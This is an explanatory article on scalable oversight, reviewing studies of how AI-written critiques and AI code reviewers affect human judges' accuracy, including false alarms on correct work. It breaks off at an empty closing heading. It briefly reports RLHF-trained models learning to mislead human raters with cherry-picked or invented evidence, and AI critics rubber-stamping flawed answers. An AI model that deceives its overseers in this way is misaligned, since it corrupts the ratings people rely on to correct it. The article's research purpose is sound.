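# When AI-Written Critiques Make Human Judges Less Accurate

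## How can a critique make a judge worse?

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a piece of work. AI developers train language models, called critics, to write critiques of other models' output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. They show these critiques to judges, the people who decide whether the output is correct. Critiques are meant to help judges notice errors they would otherwise miss, but they can also make judges less accurate. A judge may reject correct work because the critic raised a false objection, or accept flawed work because the critic missed the flaw or argued convincingly that the work was correct.

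### Why judges get critics

Developers use human ratings both to train models and to test them. The best-known way to train on these ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they repeatedly adjust the language model so that it produces answers the reward model rates highly. OpenAI used these steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer process in which developers also train on the results of automated checks when a program can check the answer.

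Human ratings also serve as tests, and good ones take a long time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, experts compared unlabeled work by models and by people. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

Judges with little time make mistakes that training can amplify. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. They compared output from the same models before and after RLHF. RLHF made people approve the output more often but barely changed how often it was correct. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and in programming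 it rose by 18 percentage points. The models were small by current standards, but the incentive does not depend on size, because a reward model that imitates raters rewards whatever they accept.

Graders also reject correct work. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to re-examine benchmark questions on which automatic graders had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. Across three benchmarks built from public exercises, the physicists attributed the failure to the model in only 4 of 152 cases. They traced the rest to grading errors or to faulty questions and reference solutions. One grading program gave no credit for a formula algebraically identical to the reference answer.

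Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both this definition and a 2016 one by Amodei and colleagues, which concerns making effective use of limited human attention. Proposed solutions include critics and debate, in which two AIs argue to the judge for opposing answers.

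How widely such methods are used outside research depends on what one counts. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. Yet Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that an AI reviewer checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and that by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. They built it because AI systems now write code faster than people can thoroughly check it.

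### From answer to verdict

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. In one example, ChatGPT is asked for a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a directory called /safedir. It writes one that checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT receives the request and the answer as text and comments on the relevant line that the check is insecure, because someone could get round it with a symbolic link (a file that points to another place on the disk) or with a directory whose name begins the same way.

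The judge can now test a specific objection. A path that begins with /safedir_private also begins with /safedir, so the function would open a file it should refuse. The objection is correct, and the judge marks the answer as flawed. In RLHF, that rating would become training data for the reward model, and later versions of the assistant should write fewer such checks. McAleese and colleagues did not run this last stage because of its cost. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models, and warned that critics might also add consistent new biases to the ratings.

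Suppose instead that ChatGPT had written the check correctly and CriticGPT had made the same comment. The comment would look just as competent, and whether it misled the judge would depend on whether the judge tested it.

The case for critics assumes that judges can tell whether a critique is right. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) say that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. This is clearly true for a one-line check of a file path, but less clear in a large codebase. In a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled several times when a comment from the AI reviewer looked wrong but turned out, after an hour of digging, to be right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade such comments found it hard to tell good ones from bad when the code was not their own.

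### Four cases and three routes to harm

The work can be correct or flawed, and the critique can be right or wrong about it.

| | Critique is right | Critique is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is flawed** | The critic names the real flaw, and the judge has a good reason to reject. | The critic misses the flaw, and the judge may accept. |
| **Work is correct** | The critic finds no flaw, and the judge has some support for accepting. | The critic reports a flaw that does not exist, and the judge may reject. |

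A real critique can mix true and false comments. A false objection to flawed work can also lead a judge to the right verdict by accident. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where the judges were AI models, reviewers classed between 30% and 75% of one weak judge's correct rejections as lucky, meaning the judge had not done the work to justify them.

A false alarm, or spurious objection, does harm by causing a false rejection. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a clear case involving two models. One had correctly answered 17 to a problem about counting circles. The reviewing model rejected the answer, citing the nine-point circle, a real geometric concept that supposedly reduced the count. In response, the first model changed its answer to 7. A person in the same position can check the geometry, trust the reviewer,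 or trust the original answer, but only checking reliably distinguishes this objection from a good one. False alarms also result partly from how developers use critics. Saunders and colleagues made their critic produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used separate scores to decide when to ask for one and whether to keep it.

A critic can also make a judge worse by missing a flaw that the judge would have found alone. Seeing a clean review, the judge looks less carefully and accepts the flawed work. The critic's silence does no such harm if the judge would have missed the flaw anyway. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Trębacz and colleagues list it as a serious risk of their code reviewer, because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In the talk, Trębacz said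 that OpenAI had begun to see people rely on the reviewer in this way, though the number of issues slipping through did not yet suggest a large problem. Praising flawed work may be worse than silence. The weakest reviewer in *Reviewer Capability* often restated the other model's reasoning in polished language and declared it correct, in one case approving an answer of 6 when the reference answer was 133.

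A persuasive wrong argument can also overturn a sound judgment. The judge follows the argument, finds it convincing and abandons a correct decision to accept or reject an answer. This differs from simply deferring to the critic or no longer looking for errors. Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF, their models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and subtly flawed causal reasoning. Those arguments came with the answers and were not critiques, so they show how AI arguments in general can mislead people. AI judges can make a similar mistake. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, judges that rejected correct answers had usually reasoned their way to the wrong verdict, for example from a slightly incorrect rule, rather than been careless.

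All three routes involve over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. The opposite error, under-reliance, means ignoring advice when it is right, and a judge who has wasted time on false alarms has good reason to drift towards it. Reducing one error can increase the other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of helping people check facts and found that the kinds of help that did the most good when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong.

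### An example in counts

In a hypothetical example, a judge grades 200 answers, 100 of them flawed, without help, and then grades a comparable set with critiques.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rejected | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Correct answers rejected | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Right verdicts | 140 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 67.5% |

The critiques help the judge catch 25 more flawed answers, as their developers wanted, but they also lead the judge to reject 30 more correct ones, so accuracy falls. An experiment that counted only the flawed answers caught would make the critiques look successful.

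Whether the critiques help depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. They reduce the share of accepted answers that are flawed from a third to 23%. Someone who must ship only sound code might gladly tolerate extra rejections for that. Ignoring the time spent reading them, the critiques in this example are worth having if accepting a flawed answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

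The share of the work that is flawed, called the base rate, matters just as much, because the same critic can lower a judge's accuracy at one base rate and raise it at another. The base rate is 50% in the example, which is convenient for experiments but may be far from what a judge meets in practice. If only 20 of the 200 answers were flawed and the judge rejected the same proportions of flawed and correct answers as before, critiques would lower the judge's accuracy from 78% to 53.5%. If 160 were flawed, critiques would raise it from 64% to 78%.

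The extra rejections could come from a change in discrimination or a change in the decision threshold. Discrimination is how well a judge tells correct work from flawed work, regardless of the judge's overall tendency to reject. A judge whose discrimination improves can catch more flaws without rejecting more correct work. The decision threshold is how much suspicion the judge needs before calling work flawed, and a judge who lowers it will reject more of both correct and flawed work. The invented judge's extra rejections come almost entirely from a lower threshold. Discrimination is slightly lower with the critiques than without them, by the usual calculation from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that separates the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the same theory to human oversight of AI, treating it as a search for cues that something is wrong.

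A similar effect has appeared in AI judges. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, and varied how much detail the recommending model appeared to give about its checking. The judges always had the evidence needed to catch each planted error, and they caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But the most susceptible judge rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account of the checking and 96% when it saw the most detailed one. Two Anthropic models were hardly affected. The added text described work done rather than giving a critique, and no people took part, but the experiment shows the danger of measuring only the share of errors caught, since a judge that rejects nearly everything can still score well.

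Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure the judge is. Calibration is how well a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts gets about ninety of them right. A critique can damage calibration without changing the verdict, by making a judge more certain of a mistake. Wen and colleagues saw people become more confident in wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, but their payment scheme discouraged people from admitting uncertainty, so the confidence figures need careful interpretation.

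Critiques can also make judges better. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported the benefit its title describes. Other kinds of imperfect AI help have also raised accuracy. In a small experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant that often made mistakes. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they had been unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) is more guarded, calling it "non-trivial" to help judges who know that an AI is usually, but not always, correct.

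## What have experiments with AI-written critiques found?

People who see AI-written critiques usually report more flaws than people who don't. OpenAI researchers found this for summaries in 2022 and for code in 2024. Both teams also ran a small test, reported in an appendix, of whether critiques lead people to more accurate verdicts, and neither found a clear gain from AI-written critiques. The models in both studies are now far out of date, so the results are better evidence of how people use critiques than of how good critics can be.

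### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to judge summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example from their data, the summary gives the setting of a story about a king called Steve as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game. For the main experiment they used longer passages, very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words each.

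The judges were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. They had to write as many criticisms of each summary as they could and rate it from 1 to 7. Some worked unaided, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with a score for how helpful it was likely to be, and could adopt any of them with a click. Some of the summaries came from the model, some from people writing honestly, and some from the same people trying to include a flaw that would be hard to spot.

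Judges who saw critiques wrote about 50% more criticisms in about the same time. Most of these came from the model, and judges edited only 15% of the ones they adopted. The experiment counted criticisms, not all of which identify real flaws, although OpenAI described the result as people finding 50% more flaws. Minor criticisms increased the most, but judges also reported more major and critical ones. Some of the model's critiques were very minor. In one published sample, all five critiques of a summary concern the word "principals". Three correctly suggest changing it to "principles", one suggests adding an "l" and another an "a".

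Saunders and colleagues recognized that judges might be adopting false criticisms, so they ran a further check on the deliberately misleading summaries. The writer of each summary, who knew its hidden flaw, decided which of the judges' criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries only | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
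| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

With the critiques, judges found many more of the planted flaws, and the share of valid criticisms hardly changed. This is good evidence that the critiques helped. But because judges wrote more criticisms overall, they also wrote more invalid ones. Every summary was flawed, so an invalid criticism could not cause a false rejection. The results therefore don't show what happens when a critic objects to a good summary.

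The ratings don't show whether critiques made judges more accurate either. Judges found something to criticize in 54% of the model's summaries when they worked unaided and in 78% when they saw critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. The harsher ratings may have been more accurate, but Saunders and colleagues had no objective measure of a summary's quality to compare them with. They acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good answer might look just like a good critique of a poor one. They also thought the task was too easy to show how much critiques could help, since people needed only about ten minutes to do it.

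### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of code, where it is easier to establish whether a flaw is real. They tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that contained known bugs. Contractors had inserted some of the bugs, and the rest had occurred naturally and been noticed by an earlier rater. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more serious on average, but less like the mistakes that models make.

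Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote the human critiques. They spent about fifty minutes on each and could run the code. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same answer without knowing their source. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% on inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers.

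A preference for a critique does not show that the critique leads to a more accurate verdict on the code. The contractors who compared critiques had a description of the known bug, so they could easily see whether a critique mentioned it. Checking the rest of the critique was harder. They agreed with one another much more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it invented a bug, so the measurements of false alarms are less reliable than those of known bugs caught.

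Those measurements nonetheless show a consistent order. Human reviewers invented the fewest bugs and raised the fewest nitpicks, CriticGPT did both more often, and ChatGPT without special training as a critic did both most often. McAleese and colleagues also gave some human reviewers CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. These reviewers often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of unaided people.

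Hallucinated bugs can get through because they are hard to distinguish from real ones. In one published critique of a short encryption program, CriticGPT objects that the program imports its encryption library under a name that an outdated and insecure library also uses. It also objects that the program throws away a tag that would reveal whether someone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. A reader who doesn't know the library well would struggle to tell.

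Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues built a search method that let them adjust this trade-off. "We do not currently know what balance is optimal", they wrote of critiques for people who rate answers for RLHF. Finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a separate model at each setting, which would have cost too much.

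### A second look at "flawless" answers

In one experiment in the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of the answers had nothing to do with code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When the researchers repeated the exercise without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time.

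McAleese and colleagues describe this as identifying hundreds of errors, which assumes that the reviewers were right. They may well have been right in most cases, since first raters do miss errors. But the two percentages could differ for at least three reasons, and the experiment doesn't show which of them apply.

One is selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and these may have been worse than average. Suppose that second raters working without critiques would mark down 6 answers in every 100, and that CriticGPT flags 25 of those 100, including all 6. The raters would then mark down 24% of the flagged answers even if they never read the critiques.

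If the critic flagged most of the answers, selection would explain much less, and the critiques themselves must have changed reviewers' minds. They could have done so by pointing out real flaws that reviewers would have missed on their own, or by persuading reviewers that good answers were bad. Both would raise the percentage. Showing some reviewers the flagged answers without the critiques would have measured the effect of selection. Finding out whether the flaws were real would also have required an independent check of the answers that reviewers marked down.

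### Two tests of verdicts

Saunders and colleagues originally hoped to measure accuracy. They asked people to compare answers, with or without critiques, and used the combined judgment of five people as the correct result. Critiques written by humans made individual judges significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced small improvements that could have been chance, and the team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labeling. The five-person standard was also weak for this purpose, because if a critique alerted a judge to a flaw that all five people had missed, the judge's correct choice would count as wrong.

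McAleese and colleagues used a much better standard of correctness, which was whether code passed automatic tests. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, in which one solution passed and the other failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to say which was correct, without running the code, and some saw a critique of each solution. The critiques made no significant difference to accuracy, even on the pairs that people found hardest. The researchers suspected that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find ones that were hard to tell apart but had generated only one critique of each. The critic was also an early version, without the search method they used later.

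This experiment came closest, of all those by the two teams, to testing whether critiques improve judgment. Every pair included a correct solution, so a false alarm about it could have misled the judge. But judges chose between two solutions instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. A judge whom the critiques made more suspicious of both could still choose the right one, so the results would not reveal a lower threshold for rejecting a solution.

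The main experiments in both studies counted flaws, mostly in work that the researchers already knew was flawed. In the hypothetical example of the judge who grades 200 answers, these experiments provide data for the row for flawed answers rejected, but almost none for the row for correct answers rejected.

### What reviewers do with the critiques

Later work on code review shows that critiques also change where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review small programs containing planted problems. They asked each developer to review one program unaided, one with a review by ChatGPT, and one with a review that listed exactly the planted problems. The developers believed this last review was also generated automatically.

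On average, developers given ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They also concentrated on the lines the AI review mentioned, whereas developers working alone commented on many parts of the code. With ChatGPT's review, they reported more low-severity problems than they did unaided, but no more high-severity ones. Even the perfect review saved them no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They were no more confident in their conclusions either.

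This shift in attention makes reviewers more likely to miss whatever the critic missed. The 89% is harder to interpret. Tufano and colleagues take it to mean that developers considered most of the issues valid, but the developers could have been wrong. Every program contained at least one planted problem, so the experiment could not show whether ChatGPT's review would make developers reject sound code.

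A larger effect appeared in a company's review of AI-generated advertisements. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI critics report problems in short product videos, such as a garbled label or a misplaced wheel. Human reviewers accept or reject each report and add any problems the critics missed. On 60 advertisements, reviewers who saw the reports marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who judged the same advertisements without the reports did so in 26%.

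One of those two had also reviewed the advertisements two weeks earlier with the reports on screen. This reviewer marked 57% of scenes as wrong with the reports and 19% without them. Declining attention explains part of the drop. In the session without reports, the reviewer spent less and less time on each advertisement, and the share of scenes marked fell from 25% in the first third of the session to 12% in the last. But even 25% is far below the 61% the reviewer had marked in those same advertisements with the reports.

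Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the reports helped reviewers see real defects or led them to see false ones, because nobody had independently established which of these scenes were defective. On 120 other scenes that did have such labels, the product critic caught 26 of the 29 defective scenes but also flagged 30 of the 91 good ones, so slightly fewer than half of its flags were right. In the main review, people accepted 75% of its reports.

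This could be over-reliance, or the reports could have helped reviewers find real defects. The critic flagged 70% of scenes in the main review, against 47% of the labeled ones, which suggests that the advertisements in the main review were worse. If the critic made mistakes at the same rates in both sets, a rough calculation suggests that about 65% of the scenes in the main review were defective. The reviewers who saw reports would then have been close to the truth, and the unaided ones would have missed more than half of the defects. But the critic probably made more mistakes in the main review than on the labeled scenes, because its developers had used the labeled scenes to choose its design and had left out scenes on which the labelers disagreed. If it flagged 60% of good scenes in the main review, instead of the 33% it flagged in the labeled set, only about a third of the scenes would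 have been defective, and the reports would have led reviewers to mark many good scenes as defective.

The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 reports from a different critic that listened for mispronounced words, perhaps because anyone can check a pronunciation by replaying the clip. They accepted 90% of reports of garbled text on a product and 61% of reports that its shape, color or markings were wrong. The layout of the review page may also have encouraged them to accept reports, since accepting one took a single click and filled in the answer, and they had to respond to every report before they could finish.

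### Four reviewers and one critique

A test in peer review was small and much less conclusive. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) used a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected in 2025. ICLR's four reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8, on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write a detailed critique of the paper without a rating, then gave the same critique to each of four new reviewers, who rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

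The new ratings are much closer together. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique, with its long list of strengths and weaknesses, may have anchored the reviewers near the middle of the scale. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the information one sees first. Two of the four reviewers never opened the paper, so the critique was practically their only evidence.

However, the study involved only one paper and four reviewers, who could easily have agreed this closely by chance. No comparable group reviewed the paper without the critique. The original reviewers were different people, and their ratings date from after the authors had replied to their comments, while the new reviewers saw no reply. The right rating is also unknown, so closer agreement could mean better judgment or a shared mistake. The study should carry no more weight than Wang and colleagues give it, as a test of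 whether their review process is workable.

Two details are still suggestive. All four reviewers found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved their work. The fourth, who did read the paper, worried that the critique might be biased. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, whereas people who used the same critique ended up near the borderline. This difference makes it harder to say which way such a critique would push a judge.

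### False critiques of correct work

The most direct experiment would be to give people work known to be correct, show some of them a false critique of it, and count how many reject the work. A search of preprints on peer review, grading and code review found no finished trial of this kind from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest recent studies each measured something different.

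*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI-assisted grading in an economics course with 354 students. For each item in the marking scheme, an AI system suggested to teaching assistants whether an essay met the requirement and what feedback to give. Students whose teaching assistants had these suggestions produced better revisions, by half a standard deviation, but did no better on a later test. The teaching assistants said the suggestions helped them notice errors they had overlooked, and that the AI's mistakes were easy to spot and correct. The trial measured the effect on students and was not designed to test whether the teaching assistants graded more accurately. In another randomized experiment, reported in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants received the AI's draft feedback only after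 they had finished grading, so the draft could not have affected the grade.

Other studies evaluated the critiques but not the verdicts people reached after reading them. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The best-rated human reviewers' criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, and those of three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. The study did not test how these criticisms would affect an editor's decision. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar worried about false positives from an AI reviewer, but the experiment recorded which version of the tool they preferred, not the accuracy of their verdicts on the code.

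The closest evidence on false critiques of correct work comes from an earlier study of students, described second-hand in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026). An automatic grader sometimes marked wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. Students were less likely to suspect a mistake when the grader said they were right. Having wrong answers marked right harmed their learning, while having right answers marked wrong harmed only some of them. The others were probably more engaged with the material. Judges may not react the same way. The students had reasons to defend their own answers, and they received a grade without an argued objection. A judge usually has no stake in the work and may find it easier to reject.

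*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned pilot in which 50 students will each review a paper and lock in their review. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the rest continue unaided for the same length of time. Comparing the two groups will show how much the feedback changes the reviews beyond what students would change on their own. To tell whether those changes are improvements, the researchers will also need to know which of the AI's objections are true. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments separated the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong, but this comparison is still missing for critiques.

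## How often do AI critics object to correct work?

Studies that test AI critics without human judges provide some of the numbers missing from the experiments with people. Researchers give a model work they know is correct and count how often it reports a flaw. The results range from under 2% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the kind of work and the wording of the request. In most of these studies the model also gives the verdict, so each piece of correct work it rejects counts as a false alarm. The studies show how many false alarms a human judge might face, but they don't measure how many the judge would believe.

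### Hardware modules

The cleanest comparison comes from chip design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) uses 114 pairs of short hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Both modules in a pair were written to the same specification, but one passes a simulated test and the other fails it. AI code generators produced 97 of the buggy modules by mistake, and engineers planted the bugs in the rest. Twelve AI models each reviewed all 228 modules, one at a time and without running them. For each module, they had to say whether it was correct or buggy and give a short reason.

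The models rejected correct modules in 325 of 1,368 judgments and accepted buggy ones in 59 of 1,368. Llama 3.3 70B missed 30 of those 59 bugs. The other eleven models each missed at most 4 of 114, so they differed mainly in how often they rejected correct code. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2 of the 114 correct modules (1.8%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 13 (11.4%), GPT-5.4 rejected 33 (28.9%) and GPT-4.1 rejected 67 (58.8%). GPT-4.1 caught more bugs than Haiku, so a test that counted only bugs caught would have ranked it higher.

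Some false alarms came from misapplying a rule of Verilog. One correct module multiplies two four-bit numbers by shifting one of them left and storing the result in eight bits. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it with 98% confidence because the shift would supposedly cut off the top bits. But Verilog does this calculation at the eight-bit width of the destination, so no bits are lost. Models also invented requirements, such as how many clock cycles a circuit may take or how it should reset, and rejected legal features of SystemVerilog, a later extension of Verilog. Such objections cite real rules and specific lines, so a judge has to know the rules well to dismiss them. The models' stated confidence would not always help the judge. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules and got 48 of them wrong.

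The answer key also contained errors. One module labeled correct contradicted its specification, and all twelve models rejected it. That module accounts for 12 of the 325 false alarms, including one of Haiku's two. Mahmud had already removed six pairs in which the module labeled buggy was correct and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Keeping them would have doubled the number of missed bugs.

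A model can also correctly judge a module buggy without identifying the actual defect. Mahmud had two AI models compare the reasons given for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts with the actual defects, and a third settle disagreements. They judged that 94% of the reasons named the real defect and that 50 asserted one that did not exist. A person checked those 50 and confirmed 48. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that used the wrong kind of reset, but they blamed legal SystemVerilog code and never mentioned the reset. A judge who relied on such a critique would correctly reject the module but then fix the wrong thing. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41%.

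### Asking for explanations and fixes

False alarms were even more common in a study of ordinary Python programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used a correct solution and a buggy one for each of more than 700 tasks from three standard collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). They asked five models whether each solution met its requirement. With one prompt, the models only had to answer yes or no, and with another they also had to explain their answer. With the longest prompt, they had to explain any objection and then fix the code.

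| Correct HumanEval programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. But every model raised more false alarms on all three collections when given the longest prompt than when asked only for a verdict. On HumanEval, the longest prompt led GPT-4o to catch the 4 bugs it had previously missed, but also to reject 77 more correct programs. Its accuracy on the equal mix of correct and buggy programs fell from 86% to 63%.

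Jin and Chen sorted the reasons behind 4,190 false alarms. Nearly half (48.2%) were broad claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would make it fail. In 14.1% of cases, the model added a requirement that the task did not contain. In most of the others, it misread the requirement or alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as stopping a loop one step early. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

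On HumanEval, GPT-4o correctly described the symptoms of the bugs it caught 98% of the time, but it correctly identified the type of bug only 59% of the time. The second figure may understate the model's accuracy. In a published example, a function that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The reviewing model pointed to that condition but classified the bug as missing logic. The bug was listed in the answer key as a wrong value, so the explanation counted as a mismatch.

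Jin and Chen think that having to justify and repair the code makes a model assume that something needs repair. The order of the answer may matter too, because their prompts asked for the verdict first and the explanation came too late to change it. The models in Mahmud's main test also gave the verdict first, and in 15 responses a model then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for instance, called a module correct and then showed that the module computed the reverse of what the specification required.

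Mahmud asked models to give the reason before the verdict and to trace the circuit step by step. With both changes, GPT-4.1's false alarm rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%. He then tested each change separately on the three models that had improved most. Tracing the circuit after the verdict lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average. Putting the reason first raised it by 7.9 points, and doing both raised it by 13.2.

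Part of that improvement came from models becoming more lenient. GPT-4.1 missed 8.8% of the bugs, up from 1.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini missed 14.0%, up from 2.6%. Gemma 4, however, more than halved its false alarms without missing any more bugs, so it got better at telling correct work from flawed work. Most models that already reasoned at length changed little.

A judge who asks the same critic for a second opinion will usually get the same mistaken objection. When Mahmud asked three models for five answers each, each model's five answers all agreed on 93% or 94% of the modules.

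An earlier study by Jin and Chen, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), also suggests that a model should do its analysis before giving a verdict. They wrote two prompts that asked the model to work through the requirement before deciding, without asking for a fix. GPT-4o accepted 72% of the correct HumanEval programs with one prompt and 85% with the other, up from 52%, though one of the prompts made it worse on MBPP. In 2026 they also reduced false alarms by running the model's proposed fix alongside the original program.

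These rates depend on more than the model. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval programs in the earlier study and 26% in the later one.

### A change in threshold

A critic can raise fewer false alarms without getting better at telling good work from bad. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three models to check step-by-step solutions to math problems. In some trials, the model's context contained an exchange in which it had checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it. In others, the context contained an unrelated exchange of similar length. The request to check the new solution was identical in both.

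The earlier repair exchange lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all three models and all five wordings of the request. This doesn't necessarily mean the models checked better. With the exchange, Ministral 3 14B, the model most prone to objecting, raised false alarms on 62.6% of correct solutions, down from 69.1% without it, but the share of flawed solutions it caught also fell, from 96.9% to 95.7%. Signal detection theory combines these two rates into d′, a measure of discrimination, by converting each to standard deviations and taking the difference. Ministral's d′ works out to about 1.37 without the exchange and 1.40 with it, practically no change.

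Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested 15 combinations of model and wording. They found a statistically significant change in threshold in 13 of them, but no significant change in discrimination in any. Discrimination may still have improved slightly, because their test was only half as sensitive to changes in discrimination as to changes in threshold, and most estimates suggested a small improvement.

Leniency helped in this case because most of the false alarms had no merit. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's and judged 41 to be wrong. In one, the model labeled a calculation about lemon trees correct but still objected that "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent". Another 8 were stricter but defensible readings, so some "false" alarms are a matter of opinion even on carefully checked work. Letting models reason before answering reduced false alarms much more than the earlier exchange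 did. The false alarm rates of the two other models, both from the Qwen family, fell from 18.5% to 6.3% and from 23.2% to 5.9%.

Jin and Chen's models became harsher when the prompt requested a fix, but they had to supply that fix in the same answer. Here the repair concerned another problem and was already finished, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The effect is not universal. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two models that barely responded to changes in wording, and in one of these the earlier exchange slightly increased false alarms. Developers who build a critic into a longer process may still change its threshold for objecting without intending to, and if they look only at the work it flags, they could mistake the change for better judgment.

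### How often an alarm is right

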